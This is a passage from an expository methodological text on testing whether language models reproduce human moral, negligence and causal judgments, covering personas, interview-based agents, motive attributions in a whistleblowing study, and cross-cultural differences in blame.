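Researchers need human answers to the alternative forms of a question because wordings meant to be equivalent rarely mean exactly the same thing. For example, someone who doesn't approve of an action may not oppose it either. If people's answers change between two forms as much as the model's do, the change is not evidence against the model.

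The first figure to report is the spread between forms. For a story asked in *F* forms, with *n* replies to each, it is

spread = √[Σ (q_f − q̄)² / (F − 1) − average of q_f(1 − q_f)/n]

where q_f is the share of "Yes" under form *f* and q̄ is the average over forms. The subtraction removes the variation that chance alone would produce. (If chance explains all of it, the result under the root can be negative, and the spread counts as zero.) With shares of 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 under four forms and 30 replies to each, the spread is about 0.25. A model like this has no single answer to the story for anyone to compare with people's.

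The other figure measures the response to meaning. If Δp is the change in people's average answer when the story is edited, and Δq the change in the model's, it is

response to meaning = Σ ΔpΔq / Σ Δp²

with the sums running over the edited stories. It is 1 if the model moves exactly as people do and 0 if its movements are unrelated to theirs. For GPT-4o-mini and the 30 reworded scenarios, it comes to 0.12. For every point by which people changed their rating, the model moved about an eighth of a point in the same direction, and more than half of even that comes from two scenarios, the rat traps and one about pizza in a morgue. The figure needs a decent number of human answers, because chance variation in Δp pulls it toward zero. The 25 answers per story in MoCa would be rather few.

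The spread and the response to meaning are useful only together. The program that always prints "No" has a spread of zero if the questions are never reversed, but its response to meaning is also zero. A model that responds to every edit in meaning may still give a different verdict when the answer options are swapped.

Giving a model all 206 MoCa stories in 12 forms each, with 30 replies to each form, would take about 74,000 short queries, far fewer than the 1.35 million Huang ran.

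## Negligence judgments, personas and individual differences

Adding a persona to a prompt also changes its wording, but researchers want this change to affect the answers. When a model is told to answer as a 61-year-old Democrat and then as a 25-year-old Republican, its answers should differ in the same ways that such people's answers do. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) used personas to rerun three experiments on how laypeople judge legal questions, one of them about negligence.

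### What makes an accident someone's fault

The law calls people negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would, and legal scholars disagree about how to define that person. The economic definition, known as the Hand formula after the judge Learned Hand, makes it negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose that reinforced sides for a truck cost $20,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of a $5 million injury. The expected loss is $50,000, so a company that does without them is negligent. A rival definition looks at what people in the same position actually do. If hardly anyone buys reinforced trucks, a company without them is behaving normally.

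Jaeger (2021) tested whether laypeople judge negligence by how common a precaution is or by whether it is worth its cost. Ninety-nine people acted as jurors in four accident cases. In one, a man suffered burns that a transport company would have prevented by using chemical trucks with reinforced sides. For each case, the jurors read whether 10% or 90% of others in the company's position would have taken the precaution, and whether the precaution was worth its cost. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating, which together made a 21-point negligence score. The score was 4.98 points higher when the precaution was common than when it was rare. It was 1.11 points higher when the precaution was worth its cost than when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance.

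Arbel gave the four cases to seven models, including GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged each case as 99 different personas and 99 times with no persona, always in a new conversation, which produced 5,529 usable answers out of 5,544. With personas, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave more weight to common practice than to cost.

The other two experiments used eight models. In one, a customer buys an item only to collect reward points, and a clerk lies either about what the item is or about the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but that the customer consented more when told that lie. Seven of the eight models reproduced each of these results. In the other experiment, a company promises that there are no fees but hides a $2.99 charge in the fine print. Like laypeople, all eight models rated the charge as more enforceable than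 consented to, and more consented to than fair.

The models were much less accurate about the size of the effects:

| Effect | People | Models with personas | Models relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common or rare precaution, on negligence (21 points) | 4.98 | 9.71 | 1.9 times |
| Precaution worth its cost or not, on negligence (21 points) | 1.11 | 4.41 | 4.0 times |
| Lie about points or item, on how much it mattered (7 points) | 0.85 | 1.40 | 1.6 times |
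| Lie about points or item, on consent (7 points) | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.3 times |

A researcher can't correct these errors by dividing every effect by the same number, because the models exaggerated three effects and understated the fourth. Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters.

The 21-point score may add to the exaggeration on negligence. Suppose people and models are all fairly confident, so a verdict of "negligent" scores 19 and a verdict of "not negligent" scores 3. The human effect of 4.98 points then corresponds to a rise of about 31 percentage points in the share of "negligent" verdicts, and the models' effect of 9.71 points corresponds to a rise of about 61. Models that give nearly the same verdict in every conversation can easily produce a rise that large.

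Jaeger's article was public before the developers trained these models, so its result may have been in the training data. Arbel argues against simple recall because legal textbooks put cost first, and a model reproducing them would have done the same, which these models did not. A model reproducing Jaeger's result should have shown almost no effect of cost, but these models showed a large one. Neither source alone explains the pattern, though a mixture of the two could.

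People may also care about cost more than the 99 jurors' answers suggest. In a later article, Jaeger found that cost-justification somewhat influences lay judgments, and that the probability of an accident has the most influence. This makes the direction of the models' cost effect more plausible, but not its size, because the 95% interval for the human effect runs from −0.35 to 2.56, well below the models' 4.41.

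### Whether the personas mattered

Without personas, the models' score rose by 8.50 points when a precaution was common and by 6.75 when it was worth its cost. Adding personas brought the cost effect closer to the human figure, reducing the error from 5.64 points to 3.30, but increased the error on common practice from 3.52 to 4.72. Personas also brought the ratio between the two effects closer to the human one. Common practice had 4.5 times as much influence as cost on people, 2.2 times on models with personas, and 1.3 times on models without them.

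Personas also brought the average ratings of the hidden fee about 0.3 points closer to laypeople's. In the consent experiment, models without personas gave the lie about points the maximum importance rating in about 73% of their answers, and personas reduced this to 42%.

These are all changes in averages, so they don't show that any persona answered as such a person would. One of Arbel's personas is Mary Alvarez, a married 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democrat and has an IQ of 102. Arbel did not match her to a real juror, whereas the whistleblowing study in the next section matched its personas to real people. Her description also includes opinions inferred from her demographics, such as that she "likely possesses traditional values with a touch of progressive thoughtfulness". Such a prompt may help mainly by stopping the model from answering as a helpful assistant.

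### The best and worst of 25 personas

Nie and colleagues had earlier tested 25 personas on MoCa with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each persona was a one-sentence description, such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist", from a collection of invented members of online communities. For each persona, they used the models' probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to calculate agreement with the pooled human answers.

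On the moral stories, the best persona was "Allen Lee is a really cool guy", with 37.1% agreement, and the worst was "Paul Brown is an anti-vaccine activist", with 18.5%. On the causal stories, the best and worst personas differed by only about five points. Nie and colleagues conclude that personas produce very different moral judgments but hardly affect causal ones.

However, the best of 25 scores will look good and the worst will look bad even if all the personas are equally good. Chance enters through the choice of stories, since a different set of 62 would have given each persona a somewhat different score. The reported 95% intervals for the moral scores are typically about ±8 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 4.1. The highest and lowest of 25 independent draws from a normal distribution are 3.93 standard errors apart on average, so

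expected gap = 3.93 × 4.1 ≈ 16 points

The actual gap of 18.6 points is barely larger. There is also no obvious reason why answers from the "really cool guy" persona should match the moral judgments of British and American survey respondents.

The calculation assumes that the personas' errors are independent, but every persona judged the same stories. If the model disagrees with people about a story whatever its persona, all 25 scores fall together and the gap between them doesn't widen. This effect appears to be large. The causal scores have a standard error of about 2.9 points, so independent errors would put the best and worst about 11 points apart, twice the gap that Nie and colleagues found. The estimate of 16 points for the moral stories is therefore probably too high as well.

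The reported intervals may be too narrow, because each story seems to have been counted twice, as it was in the interval for GPT-4's causal score. Counting each story once raises the standard error to about 5.8 points and the expected gap to 23.

A permutation test would deal with both problems. A researcher would shuffle the 25 personas' results among the personas within each story, keeping the two scorings of a story together, then calculate the gap between the best and worst totals across all stories. Repeating this thousands of times would show how large a gap arises when the persona makes no difference. Choosing the best persona on half the stories and testing it on the other half would also show whether its advantage carries over.

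The other measures suggest what a real difference might consist of. For text-davinci-002, the best and worst personas were equally poor at telling permitted acts from rejected ones in the moral stories (both had an AUC of 0.58), but their mean absolute errors were 0.27 and 0.46. The persona seems to have changed how readily or confidently the model said "Yes" more than which acts it judged acceptable.

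### Spread, groups and individuals

Nie and colleagues collected no personal details from their respondents, so nobody can check whether a Republican persona answers MoCa's stories the way Republicans do. Researchers who use personas may be making any of three claims about human variation, and testing each one requires different human data.

| Claim | Human data needed to test it |
|---|---|
| The simulated answers are as spread out as people's | Many people's answers to each question |
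| Simulated groups differ from one another as real groups do | The same, plus each person's group and enough people in every group |
| The simulation predicts a particular person better than the group's average or most common answer does | Many answers from each person, with some held back for testing, and preferably a second round of answers |

MoCa's 25 answers per story are enough for a rough test of the spread of answers, but would be too few to compare groups even if MoCa had recorded each person's group. With 12 or 13 people in each of two groups, the difference between their "Yes" shares has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires about 390 people per group.

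A simulation can reproduce the spread of answers and the differences between groups but still predict individuals poorly. On the 60/40 story in the first section, always answering "Yes" matched more individuals than answering "Yes" 60% of the time, and the same holds within a group.

Similar average ratings support none of the three claims. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, people and models gave almost the same average rating of patients' responsibility for their harmful habits (4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale), but individual models often repeated one answer.

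On groups, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a simulation got the direction of group differences right in 84.3% of 400 cases from opinion surveys, where predicting no difference counts as half right. Guessing would score 50%, so this is good evidence that models know something about how groups differ. But the cases came from families of surveys used in training, and a correct direction can go with a much exaggerated difference. (Differences between countries are the subject of a later section.)

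### Agents built from interviews

Dillion and colleagues tried to predict individuals' answers from demographics alone. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of residence of 16,000 real people who had answered the international survey on family values. Across 547,419 answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and the people's actual answers was 0.28. Even this correlation may have little to do with differences between individuals, because some of the 36 questions get higher answers than others from nearly everyone. A program that predicted the average answer to each question would therefore also have a positive correlation.

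The best evidence on individuals comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test, five economic games and five experiments, and repeated these measures two weeks later.

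The researchers gave a model some information about each participant and asked it to answer as that person. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the participant's own answers to 150 survey questions. The researchers withheld the answers they were testing and removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
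|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Short self-description written by the person | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics, a model predicted people's answers only about one point better than the most common answer did. With the interview, it did ten points better, which is half of the gap between the most common answer and people's agreement with themselves. The interview and survey together closed two thirds of that gap. So a model can predict a particular person's attitudes considerably better than the most common answer does if it has that person's own account of their life and views.

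Reports on an earlier version of the study made the agents sound more accurate than this. *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, says the agents matched people's answers "85% as accurately" as people matched their own. That figure is the agents' accuracy divided by people's agreement with themselves. In the current results, always giving the most common answer would score 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%, on the same scale.

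A model's agreement with a person can also exceed the person's agreement with themselves. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes/no question 88% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Their answers on two occasions will match about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a model that always gives their usual answer will match them 88% of the time.

Some of the interview's advantage comes from the model looking up answers in the transcripts. They state the answer to about one in ten tested questions and contain enough to infer it for about four in ten. Full interviews may not be necessary, since removing a random 80% of the transcript only lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%.

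Decision trees, which are much simpler than a language model, did about as well as the best prompt. They reached 72.6% using demographics and other survey answers, but they had to learn from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. The prompted model didn't need those answers, which is useful to a researcher with a new question.

The interviews also did not improve predictions of what people did with money. In the economic games, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Knowing a person's opinions therefore doesn't always help a model predict what they will do in a specific situation.

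The researchers did not measure causal judgments. One of the five experiments tested how perceived intent affects blame, but the researchers compared average effects in these experiments and did not score predictions of how much blame each participant assigned. The results are therefore no evidence that an interview helps a model predict whether a particular person will blame Billy for breaking the merry-go-round horse.

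### Do personas turn groups into caricatures?

Critics object that a demographic prompt makes a model imitate a stereotype. Arbel describes an experiment by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson in which members of a group answered questions as themselves and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. In some cases, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' answers than to the members'. Giving the persona a name typical of the group made the answers more realistic, and adding randomness made them less uniform.

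Park, Zou and colleagues measured several such distortions directly. The first three rows below concern the survey, and the last concerns the five experiments.

| | People | Demographics only | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
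| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's (median) | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Real conservatives and liberals hold many views that don't fit their politics. Among personas created with demographic prompts, the correlation between attitudes and ideology was more than twice as strong as among real people. A study that used such personas to test whether conservatives and liberals assign blame differently could find a difference that is smaller or absent among real people.

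The demographic prompts also did little to make the simulated people individual. The simulations' answers matched those of a model told nothing about the person 75% of the time, and the real person's answers 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, agreement was 64% with the uninformed model and 73% with the person.

Defenders of simulation can therefore argue that thin profiles are to blame. Richer profiles roughly halved each distortion in the table. They also narrowed the accuracy gap between the political groups that the model predicted best and worst from 7.9 points to 5.2, which matches the gap in how consistently those groups answered two weeks apart.

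A longer description is not enough, however. Predictions based on paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves were no more accurate than those based on demographics, and the answers were 15.6 points closer to a demographic stereotype than to the person. With the interview and survey, the answers were 3.6 points closer to the person than to the stereotype. Information about what someone thinks and has lived through seems to be what helps, and Mary Alvarez's description contains only guesses about this.

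The distortions also depend on the model. GPT-4o compressed the spread of answers very little when given demographics, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 compressed it by 30%. Training a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers removed a median of 69% of the distortions, compared with 53.5% for the best prompt. The same training with demographics alone removed only 28%.

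The reply requires a long interview with a real person for each simulated participant. This could be worthwhile for a panel that researchers question many times, but anyone who hoped to avoid recruiting people would still have to do it.

To test the approach on blame, researchers could ask interviewed participants to judge a few dozen vignettes, repeat the questions two weeks later, and compare the accuracy of the model's predictions with that of guessing the most common answer to each vignette. The vignettes should be ones that divide people, because if 95% of participants blame the same character, guessing the majority answer is right for 95% of them, and perfect knowledge of each person can add at most five percentage points.

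## The whistleblowing study and agreement beyond the verdict

Two people can think equally well of a whistleblower, one because he did his duty and the other because he wanted to protect the victims. A model that matches their ratings of his character may attribute different motives to him than either person does. Wu and Dreher (2026) tested for such differences in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*.

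In the study's story, a hospital physician named Schmitt bills a health insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Bauer keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, to the authorities or to a national newspaper.

Each respondent read one version and rated 28 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Twelve statements concern Bauer's motives: duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), helping others, self-interest, and hostility ("wanted to humiliate others"). The character rating is the average response to the other 16, which describe Bauer as honest, loyal, kind and so on.

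The human answers come from an earlier German study with two samples. One sample of 125 people read a first-hand version, in which the fraud had recently happened in their own team. The other sample of 742 people read a second-hand version, in which they heard about the events some time later. Wu and Dreher gave both versions to five models and collected 1,600 replies from each model, 200 for every combination of framing and ending. Each prompt included a persona whose age, gender and student status reflected the make-up of the corresponding human sample.

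### Similar character ratings, different motives

The models' average character ratings correlated with the first-hand sample's at 0.90 to 0.95 and with the second-hand sample's at 0.75 to 0.94. Each correlation covers only four averages, one per ending, so a high value is easy to reach. A program that gave one rating to silence and a higher one to every kind of disclosure would correlate with the first-hand averages at 0.84.

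A model can also make a large error despite a correlation this high. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92, but it rated Bauer's character almost the same for keeping quiet and for going to the newspaper (4.09 and 4.08), while people rated it 0.68 points higher for going to the newspaper.

Wu and Dreher therefore rely more on how far each rating changed when Bauer disclosed the fraud instead of keeping quiet. These are the changes for the first-hand version, averaged over the three kinds of disclosure:

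| Rating | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

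Disclosing the fraud did not raise people's ratings of Bauer's wish to help others, but it raised every model's ratings, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. With only 125 people, the human figure is uncertain by about half a point either way. But the larger sample supports it. Disclosure there lowered people's ratings by 0.08 points and raised the models' by at least 1.49.

Rescaling can correct some differences in size like those Grizzard and colleagues found, but it can't produce agreement when the models' ratings clearly rise and people's don't change.

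Part of the gap may come from how respondents read the statements, which don't specify who the "others" are. Keeping quiet helps Schmitt, while reporting the fraud helps the insurer and the patients. If people's ratings reflected both kinds of help and the models' ratings reflected mainly help for the victims, the ratings would differ even if people and models agreed about Bauer.

The average change in hostility depends heavily on the newspaper. People's average hostility rating was 2.06 for silence, 1.98 for the compliance department, 2.50 for the authorities and 3.68 for the newspaper. The models' ratings for the newspaper ranged only from 1.32 to 2.63.

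People and models also rated character differently in that case. The second-hand sample rated Bauer's character only 0.19 points higher for going to the newspaper than for keeping quiet, while the models rated it 0.52 to 2.25 points higher. So the models' verdicts don't fully match people's either, despite the high correlations.

Wu and Dreher had also tried another measure, Tucker's congruence coefficient:

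φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

Here x and y are the human and model averages for the five ratings under each of the four endings, 20 pairs in all. In the first-hand comparison, the models scored between 0.943 and 0.956, lower than the 0.964 that a program answering 3.5 to everything would have scored. Unlike a correlation, the coefficient doesn't subtract the mean of each set, so any two sets of ratings between 1 and 6 look similar. Wu and Dreher moved it to the supplement for this reason.

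### How motives go with character

Suppose two people give Bauer the same ratings for duty, helping others and self-interest, but one of them sees more hostility. That person will probably think less of Bauer's character. To estimate how much less, Wu and Dreher fitted an equation of this form:

character = a + b₁·duty + b₂·helping + b₃·self-interest + b₄·hostility + adjustments

The adjustments account for the ending and the framing. For people, b₄ was between −0.13 and −0.15, so each additional point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower. For most models, b₄ was between −0.07 and +0.01. The difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five models and fell just short of significance for Gemini (p = 0.051).

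The difference in hostility is more robust for some models than for others. Wu and Dreher repeatedly drew random subsets of the models' replies, each as large as the human samples. The difference stayed significant in more than 99% of the draws for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but in only 59% for GPT-4o.

Ceiling effects also distort the coefficients. Depending on the model, between 45% and 71% of replies gave the highest rating to all three statements about duty. Gemini did so in every reply about the compliance department ending or the authorities ending, so its duty ratings there had no variation to relate to character. When Wu and Dreher left out those two endings, the p-value for Gemini's difference in hostility rose from 0.051 to 0.714.

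The models' average hostility ratings never rose above 2.63, which causes a similar problem at the other end of the scale. Slight ill will may do little harm to a person's reputation, while real malice does a lot. A model that rarely rates anyone in the story as malicious would then show a weak link between hostility and character, even if it judged malicious people as harshly as humans do.

Each respondent also gave all the ratings in a single reply. The equation therefore describes which ratings go together, and can't show that people or models first inferred a motive and then used it to judge Bauer's character.

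### The difference between the two human samples

The second-hand sample rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than the first-hand sample (95% interval 0.13 to 0.55). The models' ratings differed by less than 0.1 points between the two framings. Wu and Dreher had set 0.20 points as the smallest difference of interest, and they could rule out a difference that large for all five models.

The human samples differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't establish that hearing about something second-hand affects people but not models. The first-hand respondents came from a university mailing list and the website of a popular-psychology magazine. Their average age was 34, and 30% were students. The second-hand respondents came from an online panel. Their average age was 49, and 6% were students.

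The prompts included the framing and the demographics, but not how participants were recruited. If readers of a psychology magazine attribute more duty to whistleblowers, the models had no way to reproduce the difference. Wu and Dreher also chose this comparison after looking at the human data and did not preregister their analyses, so they treat it as exploratory.

The personas made little difference either. The 15.7-year age gap between the samples implied a change of at most 0.22 points in any of the models' motive ratings, and usually less than 0.10. The published human data don't include each respondent's age, so it's impossible to tell whether the models understate the effect of age.

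The human samples differed most about duty when Bauer went to the compliance department or the newspaper. Almost all of the models' average duty ratings for those endings were above 5.5 out of 6, so a ceiling effect may also hide small shifts in their judgments. A better test would randomly assign people from one sample to the two framings and give the models the same versions.

### The same verdict for different reasons

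In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for reasons as well as verdicts. They selected 500 short items from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions, and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of the items. Four smaller open models matched it on 79% to 86%.

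For three of the five kinds of question, respondents also chose reasons from a fixed list. One kind asks whether an excuse is reasonable. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says they don't have to because they stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people chose as their reason that it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong".

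This difference appears throughout the excuse items, where people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%) and the models most often chose "morally wrong" (56% to 57%). Different verdicts can hardly explain the gap, because the three leading models matched the majority on 88% to 94% of these items. When asked which moral principles were at stake, people most often chose keeping promises. The models chose it much less often and put more weight on harm, respect and justice.

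Machidon and colleagues also measured the overlap between two respondents' choices of principles (the share of the chosen principles that both picked). On everyday wrongdoing, the overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people. On excuses, it averaged 0.24 between a person and a model and 0.27 between two people. A model overlapped with a person nearly as much as another person did, so the low overlap is weak evidence that models reason differently from people. The consistent shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence.

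Even that shift depends on how five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds used the categories. The toll-booth excuse can be irrelevant while the theft is morally wrong, so the two answers don't contradict each other. A more telling item involves someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon but refuses because they walked it yesterday. All three people called the excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong, although there is nothing immoral about having walked the dog the day before.

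### Main effects and interactions

A simulated experiment can also reproduce a main effect, which is the average difference that one factor makes, without reproducing an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, breaking a rule might make someone seem more of a cause only if the outcome required both people's actions.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) used language models to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, according to Hoq and Weninger's *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026). The gap was larger in an independent replication, *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) and 6 of 22 interactions (27%).

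The models may not deserve all the blame, because interactions are also harder to replicate with people. Take an experiment with two factors, each with two levels, and *n* people in each of the four groups. If σ is the standard deviation within a group, then

standard error of a main effect = σ / √n

standard error of an interaction = 2σ / √n

A researcher needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as reliably as a main effect of the same size. Some of the interactions in the original papers were therefore probably flukes, and failing to reproduce a fluke is not a mistake. Researchers could make the comparison fair by repeating the experiments with new participants and counting how many of the interactions reappear.

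Models also produce effects that people don't show. Hullman and colleagues report that in the 156-experiment replication, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations. This makes the success rate for main effects less impressive but doesn't fully account for it, because a simulation that produced significant effects 83% of the time, but in random directions, would reproduce only about 42% of the human effects.

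Hoq and Weninger tested newer models on one experiment, in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines with or without an AI-generated credibility label. The label slightly raised people's ratings, and the size of the effect depended a little on their politics. GPT-5.2 came close to the size of the main effect but showed almost no interaction with politics. Gemma 2 9B's main effect was too small, and its interaction was about four times too large. The interaction in the human data explained only about 0.2% of the variation, so any simulation would have had difficulty matching it closely.

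Training on human data can reduce exaggerated effects. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron partly on invented respondents whose answers match the averages, spreads and effects in published experiments. Chiron's average error in Cohen's d was 0.22 on 25 effects from studies it was not trained on, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general-purpose models.

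That is a large improvement, but matching the average and spread of each rating doesn't determine how two ratings are related. Chiron would therefore need a separate test on a question like Wu and Dreher's.

### Do stated reasons show what produced a verdict?

A model may judge an excuse to be bad by one process and then choose "morally wrong" because it sounds like a good reason. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises this possibility for moral explanations in general, suggesting that a model's appeals to high principle may be a style it learned in training rather than a record of how it reached its answer. Machidon and colleagues accept the point and treat the reasons in their study only as what models and people express.

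The objection has less force against Wu and Dreher. They told the models not to explain their answers, and the motive ratings, such as whether Bauer wanted to help others, are judgments about Bauer. Wu and Dreher wanted to compare these ratings with people's, as they did with the character rating.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' ethical competence published between 2020 and 2025, and found that none tested whether the models' justifications were the real grounds for their verdicts. All but one assessed the verdicts, and 33 also asked for justifications.

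Judging the quality of the reasons doesn't settle this either. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers from six models and from laypeople, partly on how well each one picked out the morally relevant details of a story. The models did at least as well as the laypeople on published stories, but three of the six did worse on new stories with irrelevant details mixed in. The comparison was harder for the models because the researchers had selected the best human answer to each story. Such ratings show whether readers find an answer perceptive, but a perceptive explanation can still be made up after the verdict.

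To check a stated reason, a researcher needs independent evidence of what drove the choice. To get such evidence, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional characters. One character, for example, chose between apartments using randomly assigned weights for features such as ceiling height. The training data never stated the weights. The researchers estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and separately asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature.

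The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When versions without this training guessed the weights, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

Even an accurate report may not come from observing the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training could have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model looks up when asked. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports some evidence of a closer connection. Deciding and reporting relied on more similar internal computations in models with accurate self-reports than in models with inaccurate ones. But both this experiment and the one with apartments involved artificial preferences, and moral verdicts may work differently.

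People's explanations have the same weakness. Plunkett and colleagues note that people can sometimes explain their own decisions accurately, but the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't tell what influenced their judgments. When a person calls the toll-booth excuse irrelevant and a model calls it morally wrong, either reason could have been produced after the verdict. The difference still matters if someone wants the model to explain moral judgments to people, but it is poor evidence of how either reached the verdict.

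Changing the story avoids this problem. If the driver at the toll booth mentions the color of the car instead of the theft, the excuse is still irrelevant but no longer involves wrongdoing. A model that rejected the original excuse only because of the theft should accept the new one.

The whistleblowing story would allow a similar test. A researcher could add that Bauer and Schmitt have hated each other for years, then see how far the character ratings fall for people and for models. Like the AMCE in MoCa, this would measure what affects the verdict without relying on stated reasons. It would also make hostility explicit for the models, which rarely inferred any from the original story.

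## Blame and causal attribution across cultures and languages

MoCa's respondents were all native English speakers from the United States or the United Kingdom, so a model that agrees with them may still disagree with people elsewhere. Psychologists have found that people in different societies explain the same act differently and give different weight to a wrongdoer's intentions, so a model that gives everyone the same answers can't agree with all of them.

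### How people's judgments differ

An observer can explain a murder by the killer's character (a dispositional explanation) or by the circumstances (a situational one). *Culture and cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) compared these explanations in three studies. In the first, American and Chinese students saw the causes of social events differently, but not the causes of physical events. In the second, English-language newspapers explained crimes more by disposition, while Chinese-language newspapers explained the same crimes more by situation. In the third, Chinese survey respondents differed in how they weighed the two kinds of cause in recent murders, and in whether they thought different circumstances might have prevented the murders.

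The result for physical events suggests that the students did not simply understand the word "cause" differently. If the same holds for vignettes, Americans and Chinese should disagree less about the story of the two wires than about the one with Claire and Daniel.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues note in *Self-Enhancement Mentality or Cognitive Preferences?* that studies disagree about whether and how attribution differs across cultures. Attribution also varies within a country. In *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, reminders of Chinese culture led Chinese students to give more external explanations, and reminders of American culture led them to give more internal ones. Adults born before China's 1978 reforms showed no such shift. A model told to answer as a Chinese person therefore has no single pattern to reproduce.

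In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) questioned 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and crop growers. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. In the stories, somebody hits another person, poisons a village well, steals a bag or breaks a food taboo. Some versions describe the act as intentional or give the person a motive. Others describe it as an accident or give the person a reason not to do it. Each participant heard four stories and rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

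Across all societies, the odds of a judgment one step more severe were 5 times as high when there was intent or a motive. For example, if half of the people who heard the accidental version called the act "bad" or worse (odds of 1 to 1), 83% would say the same of the intentional version (odds of 5 to 1). The odds were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for poisoning, but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo.

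The societies differed considerably. In the fitted model, the factor is about 3 for a society one standard deviation below the average and 8.4 for one a standard deviation above it. These factors would change the 83% in the example to 75% and 89%. The effect was largest in the two Western samples, and it was not significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island society in the Pacific. With about 32 people per society, this doesn't prove that intent has no effect there.

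People on Yasawa still took some reasons into account. Like people everywhere else in the study, they judged a blow less harshly if the person struck in self-defense or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. But they made no allowance for insanity or for mistaking a play fight for a real one, while people in Los Angeles made a large allowance for both.

Cultures can therefore differ both in how harsh their average verdict is and in how much a detail changes the verdict. Comparing models with people would require a separate AMCE for each population.

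### A match with nobody

Suppose two equally large populations rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much blame a person deserves. The average is 2 in one population and 6 in the other, so the pooled average is 4. A model that answers 4 matches the pooled average but misses each population's average by 2 points.

The general relationship is easiest to see with squared errors. For a model's rating *m* and *K* equally large populations with averages μₖ and a pooled average μ̄,

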